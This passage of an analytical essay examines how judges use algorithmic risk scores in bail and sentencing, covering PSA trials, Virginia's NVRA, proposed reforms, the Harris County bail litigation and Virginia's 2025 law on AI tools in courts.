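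Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared defendants with identical risk scores and found that recommendations for leniency helped Black defendants less than White defendants, widening the gap in who received lenient bail. Albright attributes this to differences in how closely decision-makers followed the advice. Black defendants may have come more often before judges who ignored the advice for everyone, so the finding does not show that individual judges overrode it more often when the defendant was Black.

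### Randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids many of these difficulties. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai and James Greiner arranged for judges to receive the PSA only in randomly chosen cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a trial of this kind to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, and not requiring it from someone who then did. Court records usually show only the second kind, so much of the paper is a statistical method for dealing with that gap.

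The PSA did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the PSA or a large language model made the decisions worse. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that the PSA recommended needless cash bail more often for non-White people than for White people.

These results conflict with many studies in which statistics outperformed human judgment, and with a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. This may be partly because the simulated algorithm was more elaborate than the PSA and replaced the judge entirely. One trial of one instrument cannot overturn a large literature, but it does test what courts actually do, which is give the score to a judge who then decides.

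*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received the PSA in one trial followed it 70 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of the PSA's influence, since judges who never saw it would often have made the same decision. The review also covers a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. The better judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are not particularly predictive of misconduct.

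*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of misdemeanor bail, suggests that judges under time pressure may rely on rule-like reasoning. If so, a risk score would compete with a rule the judge already uses.

Seeing a score can also change how a judge views the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues in which practicing judges sentenced hypothetical offenders. Risk information increased the sentencing disparity between poorer and richer defendants, perhaps by bringing stereotypes about poverty to mind.

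A second trial of the PSA, in Utah, is now producing results. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial to assess the PSA and to look for better decision rules, under a range of assumptions about how to weigh the possible outcomes. In the paper, "release" means that the judge required no cash bail in the case at hand, so a "released" defendant may stay in jail because of another case.

### The NVRA in 2025

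Virginia still uses the NVRA. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists no revision since the one that followed the 2012 validation.

In fiscal 2025 the Commission received scores for 4,225 people, 43 percent fewer than in 2016. It classed 49 percent of them as low risk, and 49.3 percent of the low-risk group received an alternative, up from 42 percent in 2016. Of those who received an alternative, about a third went to jail in place of prison, down from nearly half, and 28 percent received substance abuse treatment, up from 20 percent. Roughly 33 percent of low-risk offenders now receive an alternative other than jail in place of prison, up from 22 percent.

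The rate has improved, but fewer people benefit because far fewer have scores. About 1,020 low-risk offenders received an alternative in 2025, compared with 1,433 in 2016. The higher rate could reflect more treatment places, a different mix of cases or new judges. Repeating the cut-off test on recent sentences would show whether the score contributed.

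## Rules for judges: the 2020 proposals and what followed

By 2020 Virginia had a risk score that was public, simple and tested on its own offenders, but most low-risk people still received no alternative sanction. Garrett and Monahan concluded that good design is not enough, and that lawmakers also need to regulate how a score is used if officials may disregard it without examining it.

They found similar gaps outside the courtroom. In two probation districts, staff completed a risk and needs form for most people but rarely used the result when deciding how to supervise them. Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2013 and went on releasing about the same share of prisoners. (The parole evidence is weaker than it looks, since the share can stay the same while the people in it change.)

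### The six proposals

Three of Garrett and Monahan's six proposals concern the instrument. They propose that officials choose its criteria in public, because the factors and cut-offs are policy choices. Pennsylvania considered giving rural offenders fewer risk points than urban ones, a distinction that would have correlated strongly with race, and rejected the idea in 2017. They also want officials to define the risks and needs to be measured, since statistics can't settle whether "recidivism" should mean any new conviction or only a felony, or whether to count one year or three. The third proposal is to publish the instrument along with the studies behind it. Defendants can check that their scores were added correctly using only the list of points, but researchers need the underlying data to check whether the points are right.

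Virginia already did most of this. The other three proposals deal with what happened next in its courtrooms: how officials present the risk and structure the decision, and who monitors the results.

Judges tend to prefer categories such as "high risk" to numbers, but a judge who sees only a category could easily imagine that most people in it reoffend. Telling the judge that 44 of every 100 higher-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction might correct that. Garrett and Monahan are cautious about adding graphs or charts, since research has not established that they improve decisions in criminal cases.

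Garrett and Monahan want independent researchers to retest instruments regularly and study how officials use them. Judges who routinely ignore risk would face closer scrutiny, as judges in many states do when they depart from sentencing guidelines.

The First Step Act, a federal law passed in December 2018, came closest to their model. It required the Justice Department to adopt a risk instrument for about 180,000 federal prisoners, make it public, and consult an independent committee of scientists. It also required training for prison staff and regular audits of how they use the scores. But the department did not release the data from the instrument's initial design and validation. Prison systems can also make their staff follow a procedure far more easily than legislatures can make judges follow one.

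### Making the recommendation count

Virginia's recommendation is only advisory. Under a presumptive rule, a low-risk offender would receive the alternative sentence unless the judge gave a reason for not imposing it. Garrett and Monahan suggest that the form could recommend outright that the lowest-risk offenders serve no time in jail or prison. Studies suggest that a specific number can anchor judges' assessments of risk, so a definite recommendation may influence them more than a note that someone is low risk.

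At present, a judge can send the low-scoring bookkeeper who stole from an elderly employer to prison without writing anything about her score. Under the presumptive rule, the judge could still imprison her but would have to record that the betrayal outweighed the low risk. The Sentencing Commission could then periodically review such reasons and assess which were sound.

To save time, Garrett and Monahan propose a drop-down menu of reasons in the software that Virginia was introducing for its sentencing worksheets. Their sample entries are that the judge thinks the risk is higher than the score indicates, that no suitable program exists locally, and that the offender seems unlikely to respond to treatment. None of these fits the judge in the bookkeeper's case, so the menu would also need an entry for the seriousness of the crime, which limiting retributivism allows a judge to consider. Without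 that entry, judges would select reasons that weren't true, and the data would be unreliable.

The records could also give judges feedback. Appeals courts seldom overturn bail or sentencing decisions, so judges may go years without learning how their choices compare with their colleagues'. Garrett and Monahan warn that any comparison must account for local programs, or it will penalize judges in poor counties. It would also have to allow for chance.

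They would also ask judges to decide separately whether a person needs to be in custody and what treatment, if any, would help. The NVRA addresses only the first question. A low-risk thief may need no treatment, while a high-risk drug user may benefit from it most. Garrett told Amin, a Duke student, in *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report* that many low-risk people "can simply be released." If he is right, a shortage of clinics is often a poor reason to jail a low-risk person, even though his own sample menu includes it.

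In Virginia's pilot, diversion saved the state money but cost local governments money, so localities had little reason to expand their programs. Garrett and Monahan favor "justice reinvestment", which spends the savings from smaller prison populations on community alternatives. *Assessing Risk* calls this funding crucial if more treatment leads judges to jail fewer people, but the Virginia correlation cannot establish that it does.

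Any rule also has to cover the judge's other options. After Maryland's highest court restricted cash bail, the use of cash bail in Prince George's County fell 11 percent, but detention without bail rose almost 15 percent. A presumption in favor of an "alternative" would have a similar weakness in Virginia, because a judge could satisfy it by sending someone to jail instead of prison. A presumption against any time in custody would avoid this problem.

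### The Harris County case

Garrett and Monahan also looked for support in the Constitution. Their main example was *ODonnell v. Harris County*, a class action over bail for people charged with misdemeanors in the Texas county that includes Houston. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, largely sided with the arrestees. Judge Edith Brown Clement's opinion describes hearings that often lasted seconds, at which officials told arrestees not to speak. About 90 percent of the time, officials imposed the standard amount from a bail schedule and required security up front.

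When the county's pretrial services office recommended release without upfront payment, hearing officers refused 66 percent of the time. Judges reviewed the terms at a later hearing and changed them in fewer than 1 percent of cases, though Garrett and Monahan attribute the refusals to judges. Clement noted that the office's risk score added as many points for signs of poverty, such as not owning a car, as for a previous offense or missed court date. Following the score more closely would have made some of the unfairness to poor defendants part of the official procedure.

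The court first found that the arrestees had an interest protected by due process, because Texas law gives people charged with misdemeanors a right to bail and forbids officials to set it solely to keep someone locked up. It then weighed the arrestees' liberty, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the county to decide what procedures due process required. It required notice, a chance to give evidence within 48 hours of arrest, and a reasoned decision by an impartial official. The court also found a violation of equal protection, because an arrestee who couldn't pay would stay in jail while an otherwise identical arrestee who could pay would go home.

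The district court had also ordered written reasons. The Fifth Circuit refused to make the county produce "50,000 written opinions per year" and required only that officials state their reasons for each person.

Garrett and Monahan called the ruling a significant step and a missed opportunity. An official can recite a reason for each arrestee and still jail the poor as before. They argue that due process and equal protection require consistent and reliable decisions, not just that an official consider the right factors and give a reason. The Fifth Circuit did not go that far. Garrett and Monahan also concede that the Due Process Clause gives far less protection at sentencing than before trial, so even a stronger ruling in *ODonnell* might not have required Virginia judges to explain why they set the NVRA aside.

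### What survives of *ODonnell*

In a similar case, *Daves v. Dallas County*, the Fifth Circuit has since undone much of the *ODonnell* decision. In 2022 the full court held that sovereign immunity protects county judges when they issue bail schedules, and that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue them over those schedules. The full Fifth Circuit (2023) then held, contrary to *ODonnell*, that Younger abstention applied. This doctrine keeps federal courts out of pending state prosecutions if defendants have an adequate chance to raise their constitutional claims there. The vote was 8 to 7, according to the law blog 600 Camp, in *No More Bail Case* (2023). The Fifth Circuit later relied on *Daves* to order the dismissal of a suit against a Louisiana parish.

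*Daves* held that a federal court should not have heard the case. It did not find that Harris County's old bail system was fair. State courts can still use the due process argument, but it is of little use to anyone who wants a federal judge in these three states to reform a local bail system.

In November 2018, voters replaced the Harris County judges who were fighting the case. Their successors dropped a pending appeal, and a year after the election the district court approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree has lasted longer than the precedent. Under it, most people charged with misdemeanors can leave jail before trial without paying cash bail, and this default rule does not depend on each official choosing to follow a score.

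In early 2020 the court appointed Garrett to monitor the decree. He already favored the reform; while the decree awaited approval, he and Monahan had praised its provisions for data collection and monitoring. By August 2026 the monitor had filed nine reports on the judges' compliance, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Honorable Paula Goodhart* (2026).

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton asked the district court to end the decree in August 2025, citing *Daves* and newer state bail laws. Four of the county's misdemeanor judges later joined him, but the other twelve support the decree. A year after Paxton's request, the Fifth Circuit ordered the district judge, Lee Rosenthal, to rule on abstention before the November election and to follow *Daves*. On October 5, 2026, Rosenthal refused to end the decree because the requests had come years too late, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Harris County’s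 cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*.

The decree survived that challenge but may not be secure. The Fifth Circuit had already written in its August order that it did not see how the four judges could have filed sooner if they had been unable to get their own lawyers. That statement would make Rosenthal's reasoning harder to defend on appeal.

Garrett and Monahan criticized the 2018 ruling for paying too little attention to lawyers for the poor, a gap that has since closed. The Harris County Public Defender's Office states in *On the U.S. District Court Decision* (2026) that it now represents everyone at the first hearing after arrest.

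### Objections and replies

The judges who opposed written reasons in Virginia complained about the time they would take. The reasons could also be worthless, as many of Kentucky's were. Garrett and Monahan concede that a hostile judge can easily write something cursory, but reply that a sentencing commission could still review the explanations. They answer the complaint about time with the drop-down menu, which makes an empty reason even easier to give.

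The menu's totals could still be useful even if no judge thought harder about any single case. If judges in a circuit cite a lack of programs for half their refusals, the legislature learns where to spend money and can check the claim against the number of treatment places. The burden would also be far smaller than the one that troubled the Fifth Circuit. The Sentencing Commission's figures for fiscal 2025 imply that about 1,050 low-risk people received no alternative, so each circuit judge would give six or seven explanations a year.

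The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt raises a deeper objection, that punishment should not depend on predictions of future outcomes. Eric Holder, as US attorney general, warned that using group data to judge an individual can cause "fundamental unfairness." Garrett and Monahan rely on limiting retributivism and do not try to persuade pure retributivists. The legal scholar Richard Frase replies that American penalties are so inflated that courts need every major ground for reducing them.

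Both replies work best if the score is used only to lower sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found that using the NVRA also raised some, and a presumption in favor of low-risk people would not prevent those increases. The form could at least state that a missing recommendation is no reason for a harsher sentence.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that using gender as a factor violates the Equal Protection Clause, because the state lacks a substantial enough interest to justify treating men and women differently. Garrett and Monahan report other scholars' replies without endorsing them. One is that gender predicts reoffending well and that leaving it out would disadvantage women, because the score would then overstate their risk. Another is that a score the judge is free to ignore does not classify anyone. That defense would be weaker if Virginia made the recommendation presumptive, as Garrett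 and Monahan want, so their reform could make the instrument easier to challenge in court.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulations showed that stricter compliance could also hurt young defendants relative to older ones. Garrett and Monahan do not address this finding directly, though they acknowledge that Virginia judges worried about young men, and they want courts to consider the need for services separately from risk. Their rule also helps because its presumption applies only to low scores, so a judge can still be lenient with a 19-year-old who has a high one.

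### Virginia's response

Amin reports that the Sentencing Commission cited the survey of judges in an annual report and proposed new wording for the guidelines cover sheet, to tell judges that imposing a recommended alternative is not a departure from the guidelines. This clarification is useful because judges must explain departures. A judge who mistook diversion for a departure would have expected to explain diversion but not a prison sentence, the reverse of what Garrett and Monahan wanted.

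The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission also publishes case records. Its *Sentencing Guidelines Data* covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and includes the NVRA's scoring factors and recommendations alongside the sentences. Researchers could use these files to repeat the cut-off test. The files also include judges' reasons for departing from the guidelines, grouped by category. But denying a low-risk offender an alternative sentence is not a departure, so researchers can count the denials but not learn the reasons for them.

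In 2025 Virginia's legislature passed a law on algorithms in criminal justice, which took effect on July 1. Governor Glenn Youngkin had returned the bill with amendments requiring human oversight, and both chambers approved them unanimously, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*. (The JCR is a trade magazine for court reporters, whose association lobbied for the change.)

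Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), requires a human, either the judge or another responsible official, to make every decision about matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Recommendations from an AI-based tool are subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law." This wording appears to preserve existing objections without creating new ones.

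It is unclear whether the section covers the NVRA. The section defines an AI-based tool as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions, and it expressly includes decision support systems. The NVRA is a points worksheet, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense because it uses fixed steps to turn facts about a person into a recommendation. But "machine-based" may modify "algorithm" as well as "system", and a probation officer can complete the NVRA with a pencil. The section's title also suggests that legislators had something more sophisticated in mind. The case for coverage is stronger when officials use software to calculate the score.

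The answer would change little for the NVRA, because the law protects defendants from a machine that decides alone, and Virginia's judges have always made the decision themselves. The section does not require officials to test a tool, disclose how it works or explain a refusal to follow it, so a judge who ignored every NVRA recommendation would comply fully.

### Glass boxes

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that criminal courts should use AI whose workings people can fully understand, unless the government can justify an exception. They disputed that "black box" models, which are secret or very complex, predict better. Courts have often tolerated these models on that assumption. Criminal records contain many errors, which lawyers can catch more easily if they can see how a model uses each fact.

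Virginia's experience supports them on accuracy, since Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model barely outperformed the checklist. Outsiders could also measure the score's effects in court because the Commission published its form and shared its records.

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA) was a "glass box" from the start, meaning that people could see how it calculated a score. Judges still often disregarded it, mostly for reasons that a clearer model would not have changed. A defense lawyer in Virginia can check every point on the worksheet but cannot make the judge explain why they disregarded a low score.
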